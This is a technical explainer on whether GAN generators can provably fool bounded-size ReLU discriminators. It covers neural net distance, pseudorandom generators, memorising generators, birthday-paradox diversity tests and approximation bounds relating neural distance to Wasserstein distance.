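# Can a GAN generator provably fool ReLU network discriminators of bounded size?

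## Generators, ReLU discriminators and what it means to fool them

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for producing samples that resemble a body of data, such as photographs of faces. It uses two neural networks, a generator that turns random noise into samples and a discriminator that gives each sample a score. Training adjusts the discriminator so that real and generated samples score differently, and adjusts the generator so that they score alike. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator's scores no longer separate generated samples from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

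A generator that fools its discriminator has not necessarily learned the distribution of the data, because a discriminator is a network of limited size, and two distributions can differ in ways that no network of that size detects. This raises the question of whether some generator can produce output that is far from the real distribution, yet leaves almost no difference between the scores that any discriminator up to a given size gives to real and generated data. Another question is whether anyone can prove that a generator does this. Complexity theorists have worked since the early 1980s on a closely related problem, with strings of bits in place of images and Boolean circuits in place of discriminators.

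### Two versions of the game

In the original version the discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, which one reads as the probability that a sample is real. Let x be a sample from the data, z a draw of noise and G(z) the generated sample. The two networks then contest the value

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for the average over the random draw. Training moves the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. In practice the two alternate: Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator steps for each generator step, and used one in their experiments because it was cheapest.

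Suppose first that D may be any function. The best D can then be chosen separately at each point. Where the data have density a and the generator's output has density b, the point contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D) to the value, which is largest at D = a/(a + b). Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this optimal discriminator into the game's value and obtained −log 4 + 2·JS. Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard, asymmetric measure of difference) of each distribution from the equal mixture of the two. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, so the generator that does best against the optimal discriminator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

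In this sense, a discriminator stands in for a distance. Nobody can compute the JS divergence between photographs and generated images directly, because their densities are unknown. Maximising over discriminators requires only samples, and a perfect maximisation would yield the divergence.

The result depends heavily on allowing "any function whatever", since Goodfellow and colleagues proved it for models of infinite capacity. The lecture notes *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* by Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues (2018) list the argument's assumptions, which are that training finds the optimum, examples are plentiful and the discriminator is infinitely expressive. They warn against accepting the assumption about the discriminator too readily. Goodfellow's own *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) concedes that the convergence result depends on convexity, which is lost once the updates act on the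 weights of deep networks. A current textbook, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), still ties the Jensen–Shannon interpretation to the idealised case of an optimal discriminator.

Even with a perfect discriminator, the JS divergence can leave gradient-based training with no slope to follow. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel line segments in the plane. The data are uniform on a vertical segment at horizontal position 0, and the generator's output is uniform on a copy of that segment at position θ. The divergence is zero at θ = 0 but log 2 for every other θ, however close the segments are, so its gradient is zero whenever the segments don't coincide.

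They proposed the Wasserstein distance W1 instead, which for the two segments is simply |θ|. One can picture W1 as a cost of moving earth. Treat one distribution as a heap of total mass 1 and the other as the shape one wants; W1 is the least average distance that the mass has to travel. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same number in another form. For X from one distribution and Y from the other,

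W1 = the supremum of E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Written this way, W1 is already an objective for a discriminator, with plain average scores in place of the original GAN's logarithms. The Wasserstein GAN trains a network f to widen the gap in average score and a generator to close it.

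The maximum over *all* functions with Lipschitz constant up to K is K·W1, so a loose constraint merely rescales the distance. But the networks that training can reach are a small part of all such functions. To control the constant, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" of doing it. Better ways of controlling the constant would not let networks reach every such function either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Lipschitz control does not guarantee that a neural discriminator has found the maximising function.

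### ReLU networks and the distance they measure

To say anything provable one has to fix which networks count. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, use networks built from the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network on d-dimensional inputs applies a matrix and adds a constant vector, applies ReLU to every coordinate, applies the next matrix and vector, and so on, ending with a linear map to a single number:

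f(x) = A_L·ReLU( … ReLU(A_1·x + b_1) … ) + b_L.

Four numbers describe the network's complexity. The depth L is the number of matrices. The size S is the number of hidden units, meaning the coordinates to which the network applies ReLU. The Lipschitz constant Λ bounds how steep the function is. Bit precision τ means that every weight is a multiple of 2^(−τ) and has magnitude at most 2^τ. With L = 1 there are no hidden units, and the class consists of the affine functions w·x + b where w has length at most Λ.

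Depth and size are the familiar measures, but the definition also needs Λ and τ. Multiplying a network's last layer by 100 makes its gap in average score 100 times larger, so the size of a gap is meaningless until Λ is fixed. A weight with unlimited digits could carry unlimited information in a single number, so τ limits the digits, which also avoids the difficulties of computing with real numbers. Chen and colleagues focus mostly on discriminators for which all four quantities grow at most polynomially in the dimension d, which they regard as the most powerful family one could hope to use in practice.

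Restricting f in the duality formula for W1 to a class F of networks gives the neural distance of F, which is the largest value of |E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]| for f in F. Arora, Ge and colleagues introduced this idea as the neural net distance in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017). Their general definition applies a "measuring function" to the discriminator's output. The logarithm gives the original GAN objective, and the identity gives the Wasserstein one. They note in a footnote that the distance is technically a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero for two different distributions.

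If every network in F has Lipschitz constant at most Λ, the neural distance is at most Λ·W1. So a generator that is close to the target in W1 is also close in neural distance. Whether a small neural distance implies anything about W1 is disputed.

The advantage of a discriminator f is the gap |E[f(G(z))] − E[f(x)]|. A generator G *fools a class F within ε* if every f in F has an advantage of at most ε, or equivalently if the neural distance between the generator's output and the target is at most ε. The averages are over the true distributions, not a training set, so the definition doesn't depend on how much data is available. Chen and colleagues state it for a sequence of generators, one for each noise dimension m, and require the bound to hold once m is large enough. They need a sequence because "polynomial size" has no meaning for a network in one fixed dimension.

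### A coin that affine discriminators miss

A generator can fool some discriminators even when its output distribution is far from the target. For example, suppose the target is a fair coin that lands on −1 or +1, and the generator outputs 0 whatever the noise.

An affine discriminator f(x) = wx + b always scores b on the generated data and averages ½(w + b) + ½(−w + b) = b on the coin. Its advantage is zero for every w and b, because the average of an affine function depends only on the mean of the distribution, and both distributions have mean 0. So the broken generator fools the entire class with ε = 0.

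The only way to turn the point mass into the coin is to move half the mass from 0 to −1 and the other half from 0 to +1. All of the mass travels a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance W1 is 1. If the coin instead lands on −R or +R, its mean is the same and affine discriminators still have no advantage, but W1 is R. Fooling affine functions perfectly therefore gives no bound on W1.

One hidden unit already helps. The function max(0, x) scores 0 on the generated data and averages ½ on the coin, for an advantage of ½, and one can check by sliding the kink along the line that no one-unit network with Lipschitz constant 1 does better. With two units there is the network

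max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

which is just the absolute value of x. It scores 0 at 0 and 1 at both faces of the coin. Its advantage is 1, the whole of W1, so no function with Lipschitz constant 1 could improve on it. The network has depth 2, size 2 and Lipschitz constant 1, and since its weights are all 1 or −1 and its constant terms are 0, a precision of τ = 0 is enough. Over these three classes the neural distance has gone from 0 to ½ to 1 while the two distributions stayed where they were.

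In the coin example, adding two hidden units to the affine discriminator is enough to fix its failure. A generator would be more troubling if adding units didn't help until the discriminator was infeasibly large. Cryptographers call this kind of object a pseudorandom generator.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator, or PRG, stretches a short random seed into a longer string of bits that passes for random under a given class of tests. *Theory of Unconditional Pseudorandom Generators* (Hatami and Hoza, 2023) defines fooling much as above: a distribution on n-bit strings fools a function f within ε if the average of f under that distribution differs by at most ε from its average on uniformly random strings. The output of a PRG for a class of functions fools every function in the class. The standard tests are Boolean circuits, which combine input bits through AND, OR and NOT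 gates, and a circuit's size is its number of gates.

So a PRG is, more or less, a GAN generator whose target is the uniform distribution on bit strings and whose discriminators are circuits. Chen and colleagues use a single definition for both and obtain PRGs from it by replacing the networks with polynomial-size circuits. The distances are also analogous. Vadhan's textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Generators* starts with statistical distance, the largest difference in probability that any test can find between two distributions, and then allows only tests that are efficient to compute. The same kind of restriction turns W1 into the neural distance.

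Hatami and Hoza give a toy example of a generator whose seed is two random bits, u1 and u2. It outputs u1, u2 and their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the three output bits are uniform and independent, so the generator perfectly fools every function that depends on only two of them. The exclusive-or of all three output bits is always 0, but for three random bits it is 0 only half the time, so a test that computes it distinguishes the two cases with advantage ½.

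This example carries over to GANs if the bits are written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The third output is then the product of the first two, which equals |u1 + u2| − 1. The two-unit ReLU network from the coin example computes the absolute value, so a tiny ReLU network computes the generator. Its output is uniform on four corners of a cube, while the target is uniform on all eight. Half of the target's mass lies on the missing corners, each at distance 2 from the nearest occupied one, so W1 is 1. Every affine discriminator has advantage zero, as in the coin example.

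The class of tests needs a bound because, as Hatami and Hoza prove, no generator with a seed shorter than its output fools every function. Let f equal 1 on exactly those strings that the generator can produce. Its average on generated strings is 1. On uniform strings its average is at most ½, because a generator whose output is at least one bit longer than its seed can produce at most half of all strings. This f exists for every PRG, but computing it may take a very large amount of computation. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) describes the obvious method, which compares the string with the output of every possible seed and so needs a circuit of size exponential in the seed length. A PRG is good if no substantially smaller circuit can distinguish its output from uniform strings.

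### The question and what decides it

Given a target distribution and a class of ReLU networks with bounds on L, S, Λ and τ, the question is whether some generator fools the class within a small ε even though its output is at a W1 distance from the target that does not shrink as the dimension grows. The distance condition is needed because a generator that reproduces the target fools every discriminator. A positive answer would also be too easy if the target could be one that no network can generate, so Chen and colleagues consider only targets that some other ReLU network generates exactly.

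Even with the discriminators fixed, the answer depends on three further points about the generator or the proof.

Nothing so far limits the size of the generator. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) treats the generator's resources as a separate part of any definition of pseudorandomness, alongside the stretch and the class of tests. Work on removing randomness from algorithms lets the generator use more time than the tests it has to fool, whereas cryptography requires a generator that runs in some fixed polynomial time to fool tests that run in any polynomial time, including much longer ones. Similarly, a GAN generator could be allowed far more units than any discriminator in the class, or it could be required to fool discriminators much larger than itself. A theorem about the first kind of generator implies little about the second.

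A proof may also establish that a fooling generator exists without identifying it. Such proofs usually use the probabilistic method, which picks a generator at random and shows that it works with positive probability. An explicit generator is one with a known polynomial-time procedure for computing it. Vadhan's chapter calls a PRG *fully explicit* if it runs in time polynomial in the length of its output, and *mildly explicit* if it may also take time polynomial in the number of possible seeds, which is exponential in the seed length. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build the generator and test it against actual discriminators.

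Finally, proofs differ in whether they rest on an unproven assumption. Hatami and Hoza survey PRGs that need none, but these fool only restricted kinds of test. The known proofs for fooling all polynomial-time tests are conditional. For example, the Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly squares a number modulo M and outputs the last bit each time, and it fools every polynomial-time test provided that quadratic residuosity, a problem in number theory, has no good algorithm. According to *Pseudorandom Generators*, cryptographic PRGs cannot exist unless P ≠ NP, which is still open, so some assumption is hard to avoid at present. Chen and colleagues assume the existence of local PRGs, in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits. They also show that proving without assumptions that an explicit generator fools even rather small networks of constant depth could bring new lower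 bounds for threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a cutoff.

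## Fooling small discriminators with a large generator that memorises samples

If the generator can be arbitrarily large, then for every target distribution some generator fools all discriminators of bounded size, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. The generator stores a long list of samples from the target and outputs one at random. Arora and colleagues proved that about p·log(p)/ε² samples are enough to fool every discriminator with p parameters to within ε. In high dimensions, the generator's distribution can still be far from the target in Wasserstein distance, because most of the target's mass is far from every stored sample.

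### The theorem and its proof

Let v be the discriminator's vector of p parameters, rescaled to have length at most 1. Every score lies between 0 and 1. Let κ be the most that any score can change per unit change in v. κ differs from Λ, which concerns changes in the input.

The theorem allows a measuring function with values between −Δ and Δ and Lipschitz constant L_φ. It supplies a universal constant c such that, if

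n ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(κ·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²,

then n random samples from the target fool the whole class within ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). The target can be any distribution, and the dimension of the data does not appear in the bound.

Arora and colleagues leave c unspecified, but their argument gives explicit constants for plain average scores. A single discriminator's average score over the list is the mean of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such a mean strays from its expected value, gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−nε²/2) that the list's average differs from the target's average by more than ε/2.

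The class contains infinitely many discriminators, so the proof next replaces it with a finite net, a set of parameter vectors such that every v lies within ε/(4κ) of one of them. A net of (1 + 8κ/ε)^p vectors suffices. Moving from v to the nearest vector in the net changes every score by at most ε/4, so it changes the list's average and the target's average by at most ε/4 each. If these two averages differ by at most ε/2 for every discriminator in the net, they therefore differ by at most ε for every discriminator in the class.

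Finally, a union bound adds up the failure probabilities over the net. The sum is at most 2·(1 + 8κ/ε)^p·exp(−nε²/2), which falls to e^(−p) once

n ≥ (2/ε²)·(p·ln(1 + 8κ/ε) + p + ln 2).

The number of discriminators in the net grows exponentially with p, but the chance that any given discriminator's average output on the list is far from its average on the true distribution shrinks exponentially with n, so n needs to grow only a little faster than p.

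For p = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 1, the logarithm is ln 81 ≈ 4.39 and n is about 1.08 billion. Increasing κ to one million raises n to 3.8 billion. In a deep network κ can be exponential in the number of layers, but the bound depends on κ only through its logarithm. Reducing ε to 0.01 with κ = 1 raises n to about 150 billion.

The ReLU networks of bounded bit precision that Chen and colleagues study form a finite class, so the union bound can be applied directly to all of them and the net is unnecessary. With τ = 8, each weight takes one of 131,073 values, and about 640 million samples are enough for a million weights at ε = 0.1 if the scores lie in a range of width 1. For a range of width R, the number of samples grows by a factor of R².

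### Storing the list in a ReLU network

A ReLU network can hold such a list with a single hidden layer. Let the noise h be one Gaussian number, and choose cutoffs z_1 < z_2 < … < z_(n−1) that divide its range into n equally likely intervals. For each cutoff, two ReLU units make a steep ramp:

f_i(h) = [ReLU(h − z_i + δ/2) − ReLU(h − z_i − δ/2)]/δ.

The ramp is 0 to the left of z_i and 1 to the right of it, except in a strip of width δ where it climbs from one to the other. With stored samples x_1, …, x_n, the generator is

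G(h) = x_1 + (x_2 − x_1)·f_1(h) + … + (x_n − x_(n−1))·f_(n−1)(h).

When h lies in the third interval, the first two ramps equal 1, the others equal 0, and the sum is x_3. Arora and colleagues built their ramps for a more general purpose, to select one of several generator networks in a result about equilibrium. A stored point is the simplest such network.

Inside a strip, the generator outputs a blend of two neighbouring samples. The strips have total probability at most about 0.4·n·δ. With n = 10^9 samples and δ = 10^(−11), the blends make up less than half a percent of the output and add at most that much to any discriminator's advantage.

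The resulting generator has about two billion hidden units, while each discriminator has a million parameters. If the samples are 64 × 64 colour images, each consists of 12,288 numbers, and the list of memorised samples alone contains about 13 trillion numbers.

### How a larger discriminator wins

If the target is a Gaussian in d dimensions with independent coordinates of variance 1/d, two independent samples from it are typically about √2 apart. Arora and colleagues showed that if the generator's list of stored samples is polynomially long in d, a fresh sample lies at least 1.2 from every stored one with probability close to 1. Turning the generator's distribution into the target therefore requires moving nearly all the mass at least 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance W1 between them is at least 1.1.

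The same gap gives the list away to a discriminator that stores it too. Let

T(x) = the sum over i of ReLU(1 − ‖x − x_i‖₁),

where ‖x − x_i‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so T is a network of depth 3 with n(2d + 1) hidden units. It scores at least 1 on every stored sample. On a fresh sample it almost always scores 0, because the sum of absolute differences is never less than the straight-line distance, which is at least 1.2. Its advantage is close to 1.

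A smaller membership test uses only the first coordinate and puts a narrow spike at each of the n stored values. It takes about 3n units, but the spikes must be so narrow that their slopes exceed n, so the discriminator class contains this test only if it allows slopes and weights of that order. By the theorem, a discriminator with far fewer than n parameters has only a small advantage against a typical list, so an advantage near 1 requires a number of parameters roughly proportional to n, up to a logarithmic factor.

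A memorising generator thus fools only discriminators smaller than itself. Once its list of samples is fixed, a discriminator polynomially larger than the ones it fools can distinguish its output from the target distribution. Fooling discriminators of *every* polynomial size with one family of polynomial-size generators requires a different approach.

The proof draws the list at random and shows that nearly every draw works, so it doesn't give an explicit generator. For p = 1,000,000, the chance of failure is at most e^(−1,000,000). Anyone who can sample from the target can therefore draw a list and be practically certain that it works. But there is no known efficient way to check a given list, since that means finding the best of all discriminators with p parameters.

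### Estimating neural distance from samples

Arora and colleagues also used the theorem to prove a positive result about GAN training, which only has access to samples from the true distributions. They say that a distance *generalises* if its value on the samples is within ε of its value on the true distributions. Applying the theorem to both the real and the generated distributions shows that neural distance generalises from a number of samples only slightly more than proportional to p. A corollary extends this to every generator that arises during training, as long as the logarithm of their number is at most p, so the same training set can be used throughout.

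W1, by contrast, can be large between two sets of samples from the same distribution. If the generator is perfect, real and generated data both follow the Gaussian above, and the true W1 is 0. But with polynomially many samples of each, the W1 distance between the two sets is at least 1.1, because every point in one set is far from every point in the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sets is log 2, its maximum, and blurring both with a moderate amount of Gaussian noise leaves it almost as high.

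*Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (Ji and Liang, 2018) strengthened the positive result by proving a lower bound on the error of any estimator of neural distance. It also showed that computing the distance between the samples is optimal in its dependence on the sample size.

Small discriminators cannot distinguish a modest sample from the whole distribution, which makes neural distance both easy to estimate and easy to fool. The memorising generator fools them by outputting such a sample. Arora and colleagues point out that training the discriminator on more real data doesn't help, because the obstacle is its capacity. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) offers a way around this problem for restricted generators. It shows that GANs can in principle learn in W1 from polynomially many samples if the discriminators are strong against the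 particular class of generators in use. The guarantee does not cover a generator that can store an arbitrary list, unless the discriminators are large enough to recognise the list.

### The birthday-paradox test

A short list can fool a discriminator, but training may never produce such a list. Checking generated images against the training set would not settle whether it does, because the generator's list could consist entirely of images outside that set.

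However, a generator that draws from a fixed list eventually repeats samples. Among 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday, and in general a sample of about 1.18·√N drawn uniformly from N items contains a repeat half the time. The billion-sample generator above has about an even chance of repeating an image within 39,000 outputs, and a computer can detect the repeat by sorting them. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers discriminators that score one sample at a time, whereas detecting a repeat requires comparing two.

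Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test for trained GANs. They drew a batch of s generated images, used a computer to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked through them for images that a person would call duplicates. If batches of size s contained duplicates at least half the time, they estimated that the generator had about s² distinct outputs. *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2018) is a later version with more theory.

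The main dataset was CelebA, which has just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Pixel-by-pixel distance worked well as the measure of similarity for these photographs, probably because the faces are centred and aligned. The second dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small images in each of ten classes. These images were compared using the features of a trained classifier.

They tested DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN; MIX+DCGAN, which mixes three such generators; ALI, which trains an encoder from images back to noise alongside the generator; and, on CIFAR-10, Stacked GAN. The original and later figures for CelebA differ. The later figures below are from Padala and Gujar's (2018) survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*.

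| Generator and images | Batch size with duplicates at least half the time | Batch size squared |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, faces (2017) | 400 | 160,000 |
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, faces (2018) | 800 | 640,000 |
| ALI, faces (2017) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| ALI, faces (2018) | 1,200 | 1,440,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
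| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, automobiles, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |

Squaring the batch size overstates the number somewhat. For a uniform distribution the better estimate is 0.72·s², which turns 160,000 into about 115,000.

Arora and Zhang concluded that these GANs were far from learning their targets, since the number of faces that people would consider distinct is practically unlimited. The nearest training images were also quite different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply copied the training set. How the support compares in size with the training set is less certain. A support of 160,000 would make the DCGAN's output less diverse than CelebA, while 640,000 would make it three times as diverse. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) calls the method crude and infers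 from it that the support could be quite large relative to the training set.

In another experiment, which they described as a crude first test, they varied only the size of the discriminator. Diversity grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. The trend agrees with the theorem, where the list has to grow with p, but the absolute numbers don't match. *PacGAN* (2017) repeated the face experiment with a DCGAN of about 273,000 parameters, and for a discriminator of that size the formula above requires nearly 300 million samples at ε = 0.1. The theorem guarantees nothing for a list of a few hundred thousand. The test is therefore evidence that trained GANs had low diversity, but not that they had found the solution in the theorem, because their discriminators may have been much weaker than the best network of their size.

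*PacGAN* also tried a remedy that fits the observation about pairs, giving the discriminator two or more samples at once. This made near-duplicates less frequent in batches of 1,024 faces, with almost the same number of parameters. Three human reviewers voted on each batch, and the test was repeated 20 times. Adding an encoder, as ALI does, does not guarantee diversity. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that such training objectives can also come close to their optimum with a generator of small support.

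### What counts as a duplicate

The birthday test can find repeats even when a generator has a huge number of possible outputs, if a few of them are very common. If one image has probability 10% and the rest are all different, a batch of 20 contains a repeat about 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang replied, fairly, that such an uneven distribution is itself a failure of training, but it means the test measures an effective number of outputs rather than the size of the support. They found a mild case on a dataset of bedrooms, where 43 of 900 generated images had the same pattern of noise.

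The more serious difficulty is that a GAN's output is continuous, so exact duplicates essentially never occur and someone has to decide how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. *GAIT* (2019) automated this decision by counting two images as a collision when the distance between them fell below a threshold, which it set on real handwritten digits so that the estimate came out near 10, the number of digits. A stricter threshold would give a larger estimate for the same images. Arora and Zhang's human judges also applied a threshold, though an unstated one, and they could not apply it to blurry images from variational autoencoders (an older kind of generative model).

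Running the test on real data provides a baseline for the GAN's estimated support. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* did this for a GAN that imitates the output of a particle detector. With duplicates defined by the shape of the particle shower, the estimated support was 400 for the GAN and over 4,000 for data from a conventional simulation. The ratio is informative even though neither figure is a literal count. The experimenters tried several definitions of a duplicate and considered the need to define one the method's strongest limitation.

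Mądry and colleagues describe evidence from the same period that does not rely on duplicates. Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry trained classifiers on generated images, and hundreds of thousands of GAN images were about as useful for this as a few hundred real ones.

### Later measurements of diversity

The GANs in these experiments are nearly a decade old, and newer ones do much better on some measures. A common benchmark, StackedMNIST, combines three handwritten digits into one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) reports that DCGAN produces 99 of them and that StyleGAN2, a widely used later model, produces 940. The paper's own GAN produces all 1,000, in proportions closer to the real ones than those of any other model in the comparison. A full score rules out the crudest failures, but a generator that stored one image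 of each combination would also score 1,000.

When the data are discrete, distinct outputs can be counted exactly. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) counted them for records of people's attributes, in a population with 264,005 different combinations. After training on 53,506 records, a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps, produced 288,862 distinct combinations in about a million samples. Variational autoencoders typically produced more distinct combinations but covered less of the real population. A large support therefore doesn't prove good coverage, since some of the outputs may be combinations that no real person has.

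For images, *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024) estimates coverage by retrieving the closest training-set matches to generated images and counting the distinct training images retrieved. In one comparison of current model families, the smallest model reached 46% coverage and the largest 75%, although they differed by only 0.9 points on FID, the usual measure of image quality. Diversity also drops when developers compress a diffusion model to run in fewer steps. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) tested such a model on 5,000 prompts with ten images each. Further training raised the average diversity among images for the same prompt from 0.213 to 0.290.

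Recent work also distinguishes failures that a single score would combine. *CADMA* (2026) gradually moves generated samples from six of seven clusters into the seventh, and scores the thinning of the six and the crowding of the seventh separately. However, none of these measures would necessarily expose the memorising generator. A list of a billion genuine samples covers every cluster in the right proportions and retrieves nearly all of an ordinary training set, so the generator would look excellent until someone drew enough samples to find a repeat.

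## How discriminator size, depth and Lipschitz constant bound the Wasserstein distance

Small discriminators can fail to detect a memorising generator, so a small neural distance guarantees a small Wasserstein distance only if the discriminators are large enough. For arbitrary distributions, they must be exponentially large in the dimension. Much smaller networks suffice when the generator and the target both come from a suitably restricted family.

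### Two inequalities

Recall that if every network in a class F has Lipschitz constant at most Λ, then

neural distance ≤ Λ·W1.

If a discriminator has Lipschitz constant Λ, its average scores on two distributions differ by at most Λ times the Wasserstein distance W1 between them. This is because W1 is the smallest average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, and moving mass a distance t changes its score by at most Λt. The bound holds for every class of such discriminators, however small.

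The converse needs a rich class. Suppose that for every function h with Lipschitz constant 1, some network f in F stays within δ of h throughout the region where the two distributions live. Then

W1 ≤ neural distance + 2δ.

The proof starts with an h whose gap in average score equals W1, or is arbitrarily close to it, and replaces it with the nearby network f. This changes the averages on the real and generated data by at most δ each, so f still has a gap of at least W1 − 2δ. *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for general classes of test functions.

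The coin example from the first section shows that the factor of 2 cannot be improved. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best affine approximation to |x| is the constant ½, with an error of ½. No function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a larger error, so δ = ½ for affine discriminators. Their neural distance between the coin and the point mass is 0, so the inequality gives W1 ≤ 1, and W1 is exactly 1.

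### The cost of approximating every Lipschitz function

Chen and colleagues point out that an exponentially large network with one hidden layer can approximate any Lipschitz function, so with discriminators of that size, minimising the population objective is the same as learning in W1. The size is exponential because a Lipschitz function can behave differently in each small cell of a d-dimensional cube, which has about (1/δ)^d cells of width δ.

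Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, shows how fast the approximation error can fall as the number of weights P grows. For Lipschitz functions in d dimensions, networks of constant depth can achieve an error of order P^(−1/d). If the depth grows as a power of P, the error can fall as fast as P^(−2/d), but no faster. Reaching that rate takes a narrow network with about as many layers as weights. With all constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 in dimension 100 takes 10^100 weights at constant depth and 10^50 at the fastest rate, so depth at best halves the exponent in the number of weights. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) extends these results to functions with r derivatives, where the exponent in the error rate ranges from r/d to 2r/d.

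An explicit construction by Huang and colleagues shows where the saving comes from. Its width grows roughly in proportion to a number N and its depth in proportion to a number L, and for functions with Lipschitz constant 1 and values between −1 and 1 its error is at most

6d/⌊(N·L)^(2/d)⌋,

where the brackets round down. Only the product N·L matters. Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it, for the same gain in accuracy. The number of hidden units grows roughly as N·L either way, so depth saves weights but hardly any units.

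For d = 100, the unit cube has a diagonal of length 10, so a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can vary by up to 10 across it. Shifting the function and dividing it by 5 makes it fit the construction. Approximating the result within 0.02 then gives δ = 0.1 after multiplying back by 5. With these values, the formula requires N·L ≥ 30,000^50, or about 10^224. The width also includes a factor of 49·d·3^d, which is 2.5 × 10^51 regardless of N.

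A cleverer construction would need fewer units, but a counting argument gives a lower limit. A grid with spacing 0.25 in the cube has 5^100 points. Consider the functions that have a cone of height and radius 0.125 at each grid point, pointing either up or down. Each function has Lipschitz constant 1, and any two differ by 0.25 at some grid point, so no network lies within 0.1 of both. To approximate every such function to within 0.1, the class must therefore contain at least 2^(5^100) different networks. If τ = 8, each weight carries about 17 bits, so the networks need about 5 × 10^68 weights.

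This bound also applies to the deep networks. The only reason it does not rule out Yarotsky's fastest rate is that a real-valued weight can have unlimited digits. In the classes that Chen and colleagues study, τ is at most polynomial in d, so extra depth can reduce the number of weights by at most a polynomial factor.

Approximating every Lipschitz function is sufficient but not necessary for controlling W1, yet discriminators that control W1 can't be much smaller than those that do so, because the memorising generator would fool them. Chen and colleagues prove that a distribution on at most ½·(d/18)^(d/2) points lies at W1 distance at least ½ from the uniform distribution on the cube. For d = 100, that is nearly 10^37 points. The sample bound for neural distance implies that a random list of this length fools all discriminators with Lipschitz constant 1 and fewer than roughly 10^30 parameters.

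### Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded

Without a bound on Λ, the first inequality is uninformative. Scaling a network's output scales its advantage equally, so if slopes are unlimited, the neural distance is infinite between any two distributions that some network in the class can separate. Limiting the scores to the range from 0 to 1 would make the distance finite, but a steep ramp would still separate two points on a line with advantage 1, however close they are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same defect for the two line segments.

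The Lipschitz bound Λ also matters for the second inequality, because a network that approximates a function with a small Lipschitz constant may itself have a large one. Huang and colleagues' construction has a Lipschitz constant of up to about 1260·√d·N²·L³·2^(L²). They track this constant because they need it for the generator. A generator that comes arbitrarily close to the training set in W1 also comes arbitrarily close in neural distance, but only if Λ is finite.

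Computing a network's Lipschitz constant Λ exactly is hard, so practical methods use a substitute. Because ReLU has slope at most 1, Λ is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values (each is the most its matrix can stretch a vector).

Weight clipping, which the original Wasserstein GAN used, bounds this product only indirectly. A 512 × 512 matrix with entries between −0.01 and 0.01 can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 5.12, and a 64 × 64 matrix by up to 0.64. Over four such layers, the bound is 687 for width 512 and 0.17 for width 64. So the same clipping threshold can permit a very steep discriminator or force a nearly flat one, depending on the width.

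In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues proposed adding a gradient penalty to the loss of the discriminator f. The penalty is a multiple of the average of (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)², where x is a random point on a line between a real and a generated sample. It discourages steep slopes on these lines but doesn't rule them out, and the discriminator can still be steep elsewhere. So the gap measured with a discriminator trained this way may be larger than W1.

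Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. If the estimates are right, the whole network has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) recount in *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation* that spectral normalisation also led to generalisation bounds that grow polynomially with the size of the discriminator, whereas an earlier bound grew exponentially with its depth.

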